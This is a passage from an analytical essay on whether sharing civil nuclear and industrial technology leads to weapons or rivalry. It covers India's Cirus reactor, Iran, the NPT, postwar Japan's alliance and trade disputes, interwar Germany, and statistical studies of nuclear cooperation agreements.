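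Cirus mattered more for India's bomb than any other reactor. Canada agreed to supply it in the mid-1950s, mainly as aid. It ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and turn into fuel itself, so no foreign government could stop it by withholding enriched fuel. This kind of reactor needs a substance, such as heavy water, that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The United States sold India ten tons of heavy water in February 1955, years before Cirus was ready.

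At full power, Cirus could produce enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year. India promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but it did not accept IAEA inspections there. Bhabha disliked inspections in general. When Washington offered him a standard research reactor in May 1955, he declined and asked for a power reactor without the main safeguards. He called those safeguards "onerous" and "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". The Americans refused to sell one on those terms.

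The United States had other warning signs. In January 1955 Bhabha asked an American embassy official for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. Washington turned him down but did not conclude that he was interested in weapons. That September Isidor Rabi, the physicist who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee, told a State Department official that without effective international controls even India would "go into the weapons business" once it was producing plutonium.

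American officials understood the general risk but also worried about losing India to the Soviet Union. Bhabha visited the Soviet Union in July 1955, and Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin came to India that November and offered nuclear cooperation. Indian officials later made sure the Americans heard about the advantages of Soviet help. Between 1954 and 1974, the United States gave India more than $93 million in loans and grants under Atoms for Peace.

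About three-quarters of that money went to India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, which came with safeguards. India did not use Tarapur's plutonium in its 1974 test, although the station's fuel later caused a long dispute. The most expensive American help therefore contributed little to the bomb, while the reactor that made the plutonium used heavy water from a fairly small American sale. A government that judged the risk of each transfer by its price would have worried more about Tarapur than about the heavy water.

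India also needed a way to separate the plutonium from used fuel. French and American scientists had described the chemistry openly at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, which Bhabha presided over, and India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay. According to evidence Gheorghe cites, an American company, Vitro International, was responsible for variations in the plant's design, apparently without needing a licence. Gheorghe describes the plant as American technology, but this help, though useful, was much less than supplying a plant. India first produced plutonium in 1964.

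China tested its first bomb that October, two years after defeating India in a border war. A week later, Bhabha went on Indian radio and used American cost estimates for peaceful nuclear explosions to argue that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million. His estimate was far too low, but the broadcast is good evidence for the political part of the argument, since the head of a civil programme was using foreign civil research to make a bomb sound cheap. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri resisted building a weapon but approved work on peaceful nuclear explosives.

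The United States told India in 1970 that it would consider any use of Cirus plutonium in an explosive a breach of the heavy-water contract. Canada gave a similar warning in 1971. India nonetheless used the plutonium in a test on 18 May 1974, called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promises. The original agreements had not defined "peaceful" clearly enough to rule out such a test, so India obtained the plutonium without having to deceive inspectors.

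Homi Sethna, a leading figure in India's atomic energy programme, described the first cooperation agreement with the United States as "the bedrock on which our nuclear program has been built". Gheorghe nevertheless attributes India's wish for a nuclear option mainly to its fear of China. She also notes that American analysts thought India might have bought the heavy water elsewhere if it had not needed it so early. Foreign help clearly allowed India to test as early as 1974. Without American help, India would probably have tested later, but it seems unlikely that it would have given up after 1964.

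### Pakistan, Israel and Iran

Pakistan received an American research reactor and training for its scientists, and Canada supplied a power reactor near Karachi. In January 1972, a few weeks after India defeated Pakistan in war, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told a gathering of scientists that he wanted a bomb. Distillations presents Pakistan's decision to build weapons as a reaction to India's nuclear test, but Bhutto spoke before that test took place.

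Pakistan's first weapons used uranium enriched in centrifuges built from designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. There is no public evidence that they used plutonium from either the American or the Canadian reactor. Civil training has a stronger link to the weapons program. Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran Pakistan's atomic energy commission from 1972 and oversaw much of the weapons work, had studied at Argonne in the 1950s.

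The link to Atoms for Peace is weaker for Israel. The United States gave Israel a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq, which was open to inspection and made too little plutonium to matter. Israel's weapons material came from a much larger reactor at Dimona, which France helped build from the late 1950s, with heavy water from Norway. Lavoy counts Israel among the countries that diverted American nuclear help to military use, but does not say what it diverted. Israeli scientists no doubt learned something from the American programme, but Dimona is mainly evidence of what France was willing to do, and some French officials knew they were helping with a bomb.

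Iran's nuclear program began with an American research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967. In the 1970s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also trained Iranian nuclear engineers. Iran still had the reactor after its alliance with the United States ended, and IAEA inspectors learned in 2003 that Iran had secretly used it in experiments to separate tiny amounts of plutonium between 1988 and 1993. In 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to 20% to make fuel for the reactor. But the enrichment technology came largely from Khan's network, and the reactor did not produce Iran's large stock of enriched uranium.

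The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran has long insisted its nuclear work is peaceful (The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). By the IAEA's last count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade (PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

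Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again at the end of February 2026. In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed an initial deal that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By late November, talks had stalled over the same uranium (Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)).

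Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in mid-November that inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025 and that the IAEA did not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was. The agency had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Iranian lawmakers have been pushing a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

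### The treaty and the case for the programme

Lavoy accepts that Atoms for Peace made it easier for India and Pakistan to develop nuclear weapons. He defends the programme because it also produced the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons. He names Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea as places where these tools detected and defeated attempts to use civil technology for military purposes.

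Lavoy's four examples are less clear than he suggests. Inspectors found irregularities in Taiwan in the 1970s, but American pressure was the main restraint there, as it was in South Korea. Argentina and Brazil both built enrichment plants that no international inspector could visit. They gave up the military option after civilian governments replaced their generals, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. That agency borrowed its methods from IAEA safeguards, which partly supports Lavoy's argument, but inspectors did not catch either country. He also writes that American promotion helped create the appetite for nuclear research in Argentina and Brazil, so the programme may have helped cause the problem that it gets some credit for solving.

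His better argument concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which he sees as a refined version of Eisenhower's offer. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help must cooperate in developing it. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

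Baruch asked other countries to accept control first and wait for the benefits, and he failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered benefits in exchange for control, and 189 countries had joined by 2004. Some would have joined anyway, because a country that doesn't want a bomb still gains a good deal if its neighbours renounce nuclear weapons. But it is hard to imagine so many governments letting foreign inspectors in if the five nuclear-weapon states had kept both their weapons and a monopoly on nuclear energy.

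The bargain also had weaknesses that its drafters partly foresaw. A member may legally enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as inspectors can account for the material, so it can come close to building a bomb without breaking the rules. It may then leave the treaty with three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty did not bar them from building weapons.

Another weakness was that safeguards under the treaty concentrated on material that governments had declared, as Norman Wulf, a former American non-proliferation official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Wisdom of Sharing the Peaceful Atom*. The safeguards were limited in this way because their designers thought few countries could build an enrichment or reprocessing plant in secret. They were mostly right for some time, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq,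 a member of the treaty, had a large hidden weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared work in countries that accept it.

Wulf concludes that export controls and safeguards delay the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less as more countries learn to make advanced equipment. It seems fairer to say that the programme slowed the spread than that it stopped it. The delay helped when a country changed government or lost interest in a bomb before finishing one.

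### What the cases can show

Histories of single countries are good at tracing how civil supplies contributed to a nuclear explosion. India's Cirus reactor needed heavy water, the United States sold some, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Those facts hold whatever India's motives were. The histories also show how controls failed, often through vague promises, gaps in inspection and rules that nobody wanted to enforce against a valued customer.

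Case histories are much worse at showing whether foreign help causes weapons programmes. Bhabha lobbied hard for foreign technology, and he may have wanted a weapons option from early on. Suppose ten governments want a bomb and all ask for civil reactors, because reactors are the obvious place to begin. A historian who studies the ones that succeeded will find foreign help in every case, even if the help made no difference to who succeeded. The wish for a weapon would explain both why those governments asked for reactors and why they built a bomb.

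This does not absolve the suppliers. A government that already wants a bomb is the worst recipient of the technology, and is also likely to be among the most eager for it. Help can matter a great deal to such a government even if it did not create the ambition. Bhabha's radio broadcast suggests that the ambition can also grow with the programme, although people took his case seriously only after a Chinese nuclear test.

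The well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones that turned out badly. In 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, estimated that 35 to 45 countries had the knowledge to make nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them today. Most countries that received civil nuclear help never tried to build a bomb, and historians have written far less about them than about India. Statistical studies try to correct for this bias by including all the recipients.

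Japan is perhaps the hardest case to reconcile with the view that civil technology arms its recipients. It received American reactors, fuel and training, and later built its own reprocessing plants. It also has three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, North Korea and Russia. It could probably build a weapon fairly quickly, but it has never done so.

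## Postwar Japan and the view that the security settlement decides

People who hold the security-settlement view think Japan's reactors have little to do with why it never built a bomb. American troops have been in the country since 1945, its constitution renounces war, and since 1960 a treaty has committed the United States to defend it. A government in that position has much less reason to want nuclear weapons than India had in 1964.

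On this view, the security settlement also explains the rest of Japan's recovery. Foreign technology helped make Japan rich, but Japan had used its industrial strength to invade China in the 1930s, and a richer Japan might have been more dangerous. By 1945, defeat had destroyed its armed forces and discredited the men who led them. American bases then protected the country, so it did not need a large army and its neighbours had less reason to fear its recovery. Under those conditions, the United States could help Japanese companies make radios, cars and even fighter aircraft, and the worst likely result was that those companies would take customers from American ones.

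If this is right, a country under such a settlement should not become a military threat however much technology it receives, and the usual evidence is postwar Japan and West Germany. It would also follow that a country that gets similar help without such a settlement may well become a threat, and the usual evidence for that is Germany in the 1920s.

### From occupation to alliance

American officials disagreed in 1945 about how to treat defeated Japan, as Education About Asia points out, and their first policies were severe. The occupation under General Douglas MacArthur dissolved the army and navy and banned aircraft production. MacArthur's staff drafted a new constitution, in force from May 1947, in which Japan renounces war and promises not to maintain armed forces. They also targeted the *zaibatsu*, the family-owned groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi that had dominated heavy industry.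 The families had to give up their shares, and in early 1948 the occupation listed 325 companies for possible break-up.

By then American policy was changing. Relief for Japan was costing about $400 million a year, and the Communists were winning the civil war in China. In January 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, said publicly that Japan should become strong enough to support itself and to help deter any new totalitarian threat in Asia. George Kennan visited in March and advised putting economic recovery ahead of further reform, and President Truman approved that policy in October. The occupation eventually split up only eleven of the 325 companies. The order of events favours the security-settlement view, since Japan had no army and a large American garrison before the United States decided to rebuild its industry.

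Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker, arrived in February 1949 to stop inflation. He made the government run a budget surplus, cut subsidies, stopped new lending by the state's reconstruction bank and fixed the yen at 360 to the dollar, a rate that lasted until 1971. Prices steadied, but many companies failed or laid off workers, and by the spring of 1950 Japan was in recession.

The Korean War, which began that June, rescued many manufacturers. Toyota, which had been close to bankruptcy, sold several thousand trucks to the US Army. In 1952 and 1953 American military spending brought in more than $800 million a year, over a third of Japan's foreign-currency income. The government warned in its economic white paper in 1953 that the economy could not function without this spending.

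In September 1951 Japan signed a peace treaty with 48 countries in San Francisco and, on the same day, a security treaty with the United States. Japan regained its sovereignty the following April. The security treaty let American troops stay in Japan and put down disturbances there, but it did not commit the United States to defend the country. In 1955 Japan joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on world trade, but 14 of the 32 members refused to give it the same trade terms as other members.

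For most of the 1950s the settlement was incomplete, and the partnership looked weak. *America's Role in the Making of Japan's Economic Miracle* (Beckley, Horiuchi and Miller, 2018) quotes an American ambassador who reported that Japan saw itself as a nation "forced by circumstances to cooperate". In 1956 Prime Minister Ichiro Hatoyama restored relations with the Soviet Union, and his successor, Tanzan Ishibashi, wanted to do the same with communist China. Ishibashi fell ill after about two months in office, and Nobusuke Kishi replaced him in February 1957. Kishi was a firm anti-communist whom the Americans had once held as a suspected war criminal. Washington agreed to renegotiate the treaty, and the version signed in January 1960 contained the American promise to defend Japan.

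### How the technology arrived

Japan was short of dollars, so its government controlled what companies could buy abroad. From 1950 to 1964 ministers set a foreign-currency budget for each kind of import, and a study for Japan's Ministry of Finance describes the general rule as prohibition with exceptions. Under the Foreign Investment Law of 1950, a company also needed a minister's permission for any foreign technology licence that ran for more than a year and required payment in foreign currency. The law favoured contracts that would improve the balance of payments or develop important industries.

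The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) did most of the screening and could hold up a contract until the foreign seller offered better terms. Because the law also restricted foreign ownership, licensing was often the only way an American company could earn money in Japan. IBM, for example, had to license its basic computer patents to Japanese competitors in 1960 before the government would let it manufacture there.

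Okazaki and Kiyota (2003), in *Japan's Technology Acquisition Management Policy and Corporate Performance*, used company records to study the effects of the screening, comparing the years of strict control with the periods after the government relaxed the rules in 1961 and 1968. Under strict control, companies with large sales and many earlier licences were more likely to get another. Companies that acquired technology also increased their output and productivity faster and spent more on research, but only while the rules were strict. The data do not show whether this was because officials chose technologies and companies well or because the chosen companies' competitors could not get the same technology.

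The best-known licence went to a company that the system did not favour. In 1953 a small Tokyo manufacturer, later renamed Sony, agreed to pay the American company Western Electric $25,000 to license its transistor patents. MITI did not approve the payment until early 1954, a delay that fits the preference for large companies that Okazaki and Kiyota found. The licence let Sony make transistors but did not include a working production line. Kazuo Iwama, a Sony engineer, toured American factories and laboratories in early 1954, and his colleagues built their own equipment from the letters he sent home describing what he had seen. Western Electric had suggested making hearing aids, but Sony worked out how to make transistors that could handle radio frequencies and put a transistor radio on sale in 1955.

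Japan also acquired know-how that needed no licence. Occupation engineers who wanted reliable telephone and radio equipment ran management courses for Japanese manufacturers in 1949 and 1950. In the summer of 1950 the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers invited the American statistician W. Edwards Deming to lecture on quality control. He taught manufacturers to measure samples from the production line and plot the results on a chart with an upper and a lower limit. Variation within the limits is normal, and adjusting the machine in response usually makes its output worse. A result outside the limits suggests a particular fault that someone can find and fix. The method cost almost nothing to pass on. By the early 1980s Ford was hiring Deming to teach it in Detroit.

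The Japan Productivity Center, which business leaders founded in 1955 with American funding, copied the Marshall Plan's study trips. Over the next decade it sent several thousand managers, engineers and union officials abroad, mostly to the United States. It promised that workers would not lose their jobs because of higher productivity and would share the gains. Japan's largest union federation still refused to take part.

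Between 1950 and 1972, Japanese companies signed about 12,000 technical assistance contracts with foreign partners, according to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024). James Abegglen and George Stalk, in *Kaisha* (1985), counted almost 42,000 contracts for foreign technology between 1951 and early 1984, costing about $17 billion in total. That sum was roughly a sixth of what the United States spent on research and development in 1984 alone.

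Japanese companies could use the technology they bought because they were already highly skilled. According to the National Academies, Japanese industry had become much more competitive internationally by the 1930s. In 1929 the British company Platt Brothers, one of the world's leading makers of textile machinery, bought a licence for an automatic loom that Sakichi Toyoda had invented. After the war, military engineers applied their knowledge to civilian work. Tadashi Matsudaira, for example, had studied dangerous vibrations in naval aircraft and later worked on vibration in the high-speed trains Japan introduced in 1964.

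The credit can't be divided exactly between Japanese skills and foreign technology, but growth estimates give a rough upper limit on the technology's direct contribution. In *How Japan's Economy Grew So Fast* (1976), Edward Denison and William Chung estimated that new knowledge of all kinds, foreign and Japanese, accounted for about 2 of the 8.8 percentage points of annual growth from 1953 to 1971. More capital, more labour, larger-scale production and the movement of workers out of farming accounted for most of the rest. Foreign technology's indirect contribution was probably bigger, since companies built many of their new factories to use foreign methods.

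### What the alliance added

Beckley and colleagues tried to measure how much faster Japan grew because of the alliance. They built a "synthetic Japan", an average of other countries weighted so that its income per head followed almost the same path as Japan's until 1958, when the alliance began to tighten. Austria made up 43% of it, and South Korea, Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia made up most of the rest. From 1958 to 1968, real income per head grew by 9.3% a year in Japan and by 3.6% in the synthetic Japan. None of the 48 other countries they tested showed as sharp a break in 1958. When they moved the starting date to 1951, they found no break in Japan, which suggests that Korean War orders were not the turning point.

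The alliance cannot be credited with the whole difference. Indonesia and the Philippines had nothing like Japan's engineers or factories, so they are poor guides to what Japan would have done without it. The statistical model could not adjust for education or investment, because figures for enough countries begin only in 1950. South Korea and the Philippines also had American alliances, although this would tend to make the estimate too low.

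The policy changes the paper describes are better evidence. In 1958 foreign loans to Japan doubled, largely because of American efforts. The United States stopped pressing Japan to build up its forces, and Japanese defence spending fell by a fifth as a share of the economy between 1958 and 1960. President Eisenhower resisted most demands for protection from Japanese goods, and American purchases from Japan rose by more than 150% in the same two years. The settlement therefore not only made Japan safe but also, along with technology, helped make it rich, because it gave Japan customers and spared it much of the cost of defence.

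### From partner to commercial rival

*A Cold War that Unleashed a Rising Sun* (Van Sant, 2004), a review of Aaron Forsberg's history of the period, traces later trade disputes to this bargain between a United States preoccupied with security and an increasingly rich Japan. By the 1980s, Japanese companies were outselling American ones in several industries they had learned from Americans.

Memory chips were the most dramatic case. Irwin (1996) reports in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that the American share of the market for the main type of memory chip fell from 70% to 20% between 1978 and 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. He thinks that sympathisers of the American industry greatly exaggerated MITI's part in this shift. Japanese chipmakers' close ties to banks probably helped them survive bad years. American companies suffered from a strong dollar and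 quality problems, and were slow to adopt new production methods.

In 1985 demand slumped, and all but two of the American companies that made these chips for sale stopped making them. The American industry accused Japanese companies of selling below cost and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. The two governments agreed in 1986 that Japan would stop its companies from selling chips too cheaply, in the United States or elsewhere. A secret letter mentioned an expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

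MITI had no legal power to make companies obey, and at first they largely did not. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. It was the first time since the war that the United States had retaliated against Japan over trade, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War* (1987).

The agreement did little to help the industry that had asked for it. Because MITI held back exports, prices rose, and Japanese companies reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 from one type of memory chip. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) concludes that the minimum prices hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because they did not apply inside Japan and so raised costs for foreign companies that used chips but not for their Japanese competitors. The foreign share of the Japanese market did reach 20.2%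 at the end of 1992, but by then American companies were doing well in microprocessors, and Irwin thinks the agreement contributed little to their recovery.

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the controllers. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries, and the export papers described the machines as simpler models. When the news came out in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the next year Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines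 arrived, so it remains uncertain how much damage the sales did. The Toshiba affair is still awkward for the security-settlement view, because a Japanese company helped a military rival of the United States even though Japan itself was no military threat.

The FSX dispute was about a fighter aircraft. The United States had been sharing aircraft technology with Japan since the 1950s, and by the late 1980s Japan's forces had used 36 types of aircraft, 16 of which Japanese and American companies had produced together. In 1982 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned that these programmes had largely built Japan's aircraft industry, and quoted an earlier Pentagon report that called the release of know-how "an irreversible decision".

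In 1985 Japan decided to develop its next fighter alone. The Pentagon pressed it to cooperate instead, and in November 1988 the two governments agreed to base the aircraft on the American F-16. Japan would pay for the whole development programme, and American companies would do 40% of the work. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department feared that Japanese companies would use what they learned to build airliners and compete with Boeing. President George H. W. Bush reopened the signed agreement. The revised version of April 1989 gave American companies a firmer share of production, easier access to Japanese radar and wing technology, and tighter limits on what Japan would receive.

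The US Air Force then reviewed more than 10,500 F-16 documents. It released 92% of them, refused 5% and released most of the others after altering them. American engineers working in Japan had to teach their Japanese colleagues without revealing anything on the restricted list, and engineers from both countries complained about the rules. *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* observes that Washington was applying the kind of controls it had developed against the Soviet Union to an ally.

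The fear about airliners proved wrong. The FSX fighter first flew in 1995, and Japan bought fewer than a hundred. Japanese companies make large parts of Boeing's aircraft, but Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which led the project, cancelled its own small passenger jet in 2023.

### Relative gains and the survival of the alliance

In the FSX dispute American officials worried less about whether the United States would gain than about whether Japan would gain more. Suppose a transfer would add $10 billion to American income and $24 billion to Japan's. A government that cared only about its own gain would agree to it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco suggested in 1988 that governments also care about the gap, and wrote the value of a deal as

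U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. In this example the gap is 14, so the deal is worth 10 − 14k to the United States. It is worth 10 if k is zero and 3 if k is 0.5. If k is above about 0.71, the value is negative, and the United States would turn down a deal that made it richer.

The size of k depends on what the partner might do with its gains. It is high for a hostile state that could spend them on weapons, and lower for an ally, especially one that hosts the giver's troops. One could extend Grieco's formula by making k negative when the two states share an enemy, as when a richer Japan strengthened the American side against the Soviet Union. This would explain why Washington tolerated Japanese trade barriers around 1960, when Japan was poor and the Soviet threat was at its height, but objected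 to much lower ones in 1989.

By then many Americans had become very sensitive to the gap. *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* (Borrus and Zysman, 1990) warned that relative economic decline and the loss of technological leadership would soon weaken American power. Pew Research Center (1989) reported that 70% of Americans thought increased foreign investment in the United States was bad, and that a very large share regarded Japan as the world's leading economic power. According to *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), a poll soon after Reagan left office found that Japan had replaced the Soviet Union as the country Americans saw as the greatest threat.

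Even so, neither government tried to end the alliance. Japan relied on American protection and customers, which helps explain why it made concessions on chips in 1986 and agreed to renegotiate the FSX deal after signing it. The United States needed its Japanese bases, and Japan was paying a growing share of their cost. Japanese investors had also bought about 35% of the debt the US Treasury sold during Reagan's first term. Inside the American government, the Pentagon and the State Department defended the alliance against trade officials.

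Luck probably also helped the alliance survive. Japanese share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and South Korean companies became the main challengers in memory chips. The alliance lasted through about a decade of intense rivalry but was never tested by Japan overtaking the United States.

### Rearmed allies and nuclear weapons

West Germany is a harder test than Japan because it built a large army. The United States proposed German rearmament in 1950, five years after the war. France suggested putting German soldiers into a European army, but its parliament rejected the plan in August 1954. Under the agreements that replaced it, West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and put its combat forces under NATO command. Britain promised to keep troops on the continent, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on West German soil.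 By the late 1960s West Germany had more than 450,000 soldiers, and its western neighbours relied on them for defence.

West Germany's nuclear promise was less firm. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, recounts that Adenauer told President Kennedy the promise held only while circumstances stayed the same. In the summer of 1956, newspapers reported that the United States planned large troop cuts. West Germany then joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons, which Charles de Gaulle stopped in June 1958. West Germany resisted what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty for another decade.

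Lanoszka found similar behaviour in Japan and South Korea. He argues that allies judge an American guarantee largely by the American troops near them, and become interested in nuclear weapons when they expect those troops to leave. The table summarises his account of the three cases.

| Country | What made it doubt American protection | What it did | What led it to accept limits |
|---|---|---|---|
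| West Germany | Reports of troop cuts in 1956 | Joined a joint weapons project, then put off signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1969 | Mainly domestic politics and Chancellor Willy Brandt's wish for better relations with the Soviet bloc |
| Japan | China's nuclear test in 1964, then the American retreat from Vietnam | Developed technology that would shorten the path to a bomb, and ratified the treaty only in 1976 | Mainly domestic politics and an acceptable inspection agreement |
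| South Korea | President Nixon's withdrawal of an American division, planned in 1970 | Began a secret weapons programme | American pressure, helped by its dependence on the United States for money and technology |

Lanoszka concludes from these cases that alliances are better at preventing interest in nuclear weapons than at ending it. Even South Korea, the clearest success for American pressure, kept breaking safeguards rules into the early 1980s. Gene Gerzhoy gives the United States more credit, arguing that its threats to abandon allies restrained them. Lanoszka's own evidence supports Gerzhoy to some extent, and suggests that an ally that depends on protection may not need to hear an explicit threat. Brandt and his adviser Egon Bahr feared that West Germany would be isolated if it refused to sign, and Bahr was especially worried about straining relations with its American protector.

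These findings weaken the idea that a security settlement, once made, decides the outcome. More than half of the roughly thirty states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States, and two NATO members, Britain and France, built them. But neither became hostile to the United States as a result, and West Germany and Japan never built a bomb. The record supports the more modest view that a security guarantee reduces an ally's demand for nuclear weapons for as long as the ally believes in it. The guarantor has to maintain that belief, mostly by keeping troops abroad.

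### Germany after 1924

Germany had also received a lot of American money after the First World War. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations, and the German currency collapsed. The next year a committee under the American banker Charles Dawes proposed lower payments, rising over several years to 2.5 billion marks a year. Germany would pay in marks to an American official in Berlin, who would change them into foreign currency only when doing so would not endanger the mark. A loan of about $200 million, more than half of it raised in New York, helped start the plan.

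The Dawes loan reassured private investors, who lent far more. German cities, banks and companies sold bonds in New York, and General Motors bought the carmaker Opel in 1929. Germany later defaulted on much of this debt. Stephen Schuker, in *American "Reparations" to Germany, 1919–33* (1988), calculated that, after adjusting for prices, Germans kept almost four times as much American money as West Germany received under the Marshall Plan.

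Interwar Germany had no lasting security settlement. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men, but the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and an accompanying American promise to defend France lapsed. The last American occupation troops left the Rhineland in early 1923, before the big loans began. Allied arms inspectors left Germany in 1927 and the remaining occupation troops in 1930. Meanwhile, the German army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Hitler reintroduced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and neither Britain nor France used force to stop him.

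Germany received American money after both world wars and became a threat only after the first, when no troops or guarantee came with the money. This comparison is not decisive, because a great deal else had changed by the time of West Germany. Many Germans refused to believe that their army had lost the war in 1918, which was hardly possible in 1945. West Germans also had Soviet troops on their border, unlike Germans in the 1920s. And the earlier money came from private lenders, who could stop lending at the first sign of trouble and did.

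Someone who believes that sharing makes partners could also point to the timing of the Nazis' rise and argue that sharing was working until the loans stopped. In May 1928, after nearly four years of foreign loans and recovery, the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote. American lending then dried up, the Depression began, and unemployment reached about six million in early 1932. That July they won 37%. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. They do show that large loans and a few good years were not enough to keep Germany peaceful, and that once its politics had changed, no force was in place to restrain it.

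### Whether prosperity kept the settlement in place

A settlement between democracies also needs voters to tolerate it, and in 1960 many Japanese opposed the revised security treaty. When Socialist members of parliament tried to block it, Kishi had 500 policemen remove them, and the remaining members approved the treaty without the opposition. Millions of people joined protests and strikes that June. Eisenhower cancelled a visit to Tokyo, and Kishi resigned.

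His successor, Hayato Ikeda, shifted the political focus to the economy. That November he announced a plan to double national income in ten years, and the Kennedy administration lowered tariffs on Japanese goods in 1961 partly to help him. Incomes doubled ahead of schedule. Since 1970 either government has been able to end the treaty with a year's notice, but neither has done so. West German politics moved in the same direction. The Social Democrats had fought rearmament in the 1950s, but they accepted NATO in 1960 after losing three elections to the party that had governed during the boom.

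This objection is serious because it suggests that technology and trade, which the security-settlement view treats as secondary, helped preserve the settlement itself. It does not show that prosperity would have been enough to preserve it without the troops. The secret American payments to Kishi's party that began in 1958 suggest that Washington was unwilling to rely on rising incomes to win elections.

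Other American partners suggest what each factor does without the other. The Philippines had American bases and a defence treaty but grew far more slowly than Japan, and in 1991 its senate voted to close the largest remaining base. However, the country kept the treaty, and as a former American colony it had its own reasons to resent foreign troops. Neutral Austria has had no foreign garrison since 1955. It grew rich and has threatened nobody, but it was too small to pose much of a threat.

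## Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons? The statistical evidence

India and Japan support opposite conclusions about whether civil nuclear help leads to weapons, so people can cite whichever country suits their argument. Since 2009, several political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing all countries over several decades. Their measurements are better than those for any other part of the dispute over technology transfer, but their results still seem to conflict. Some found that civil help spreads weapons, while others found that governments have largely contained the danger.

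### Agreements of every kind

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements signed from 1950 to 2000 in which two governments arranged to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to acquire a weapon, especially if they also faced military threats.

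His explanation starts from the argument that civil help makes a bomb cheaper, and adds that the saving matters most to a country under threat. A government with no enemies may ignore the opportunity, but one that has just lost a war may not. In simplified form, the claim is

R = a + bH + cT + dHT

where R is a score that rises with the chance of starting a weapons programme, H is the number of agreements and T is the level of threat. One more agreement raises the score by b + dT. If d is positive, as Fuhrmann's argument implies, the same agreement is riskier with a threatened country than with a safe one.

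The most disputed part of Fuhrmann's finding is its breadth, since he reports that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk. A small research reactor makes very little plutonium, but the people who run it learn to handle radioactive material and control a chain reaction, and they can later use those skills in a military laboratory. He concludes that no kind of nuclear help is "proliferation-proof" and that suppliers should reconsider giving it.

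However, the number of agreements a country signed is a rough measure of the help it received. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Ireland and New Zealand, signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The count may partly reflect how interested a government was in nuclear technology, or how many supplier countries it was on good terms with.

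Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a companion study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favour other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has its own reason to want a bomb, which would make help look more harmful than it is. An ally with a security guarantee has less reason to want one, which would make help look safer than it is. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

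### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

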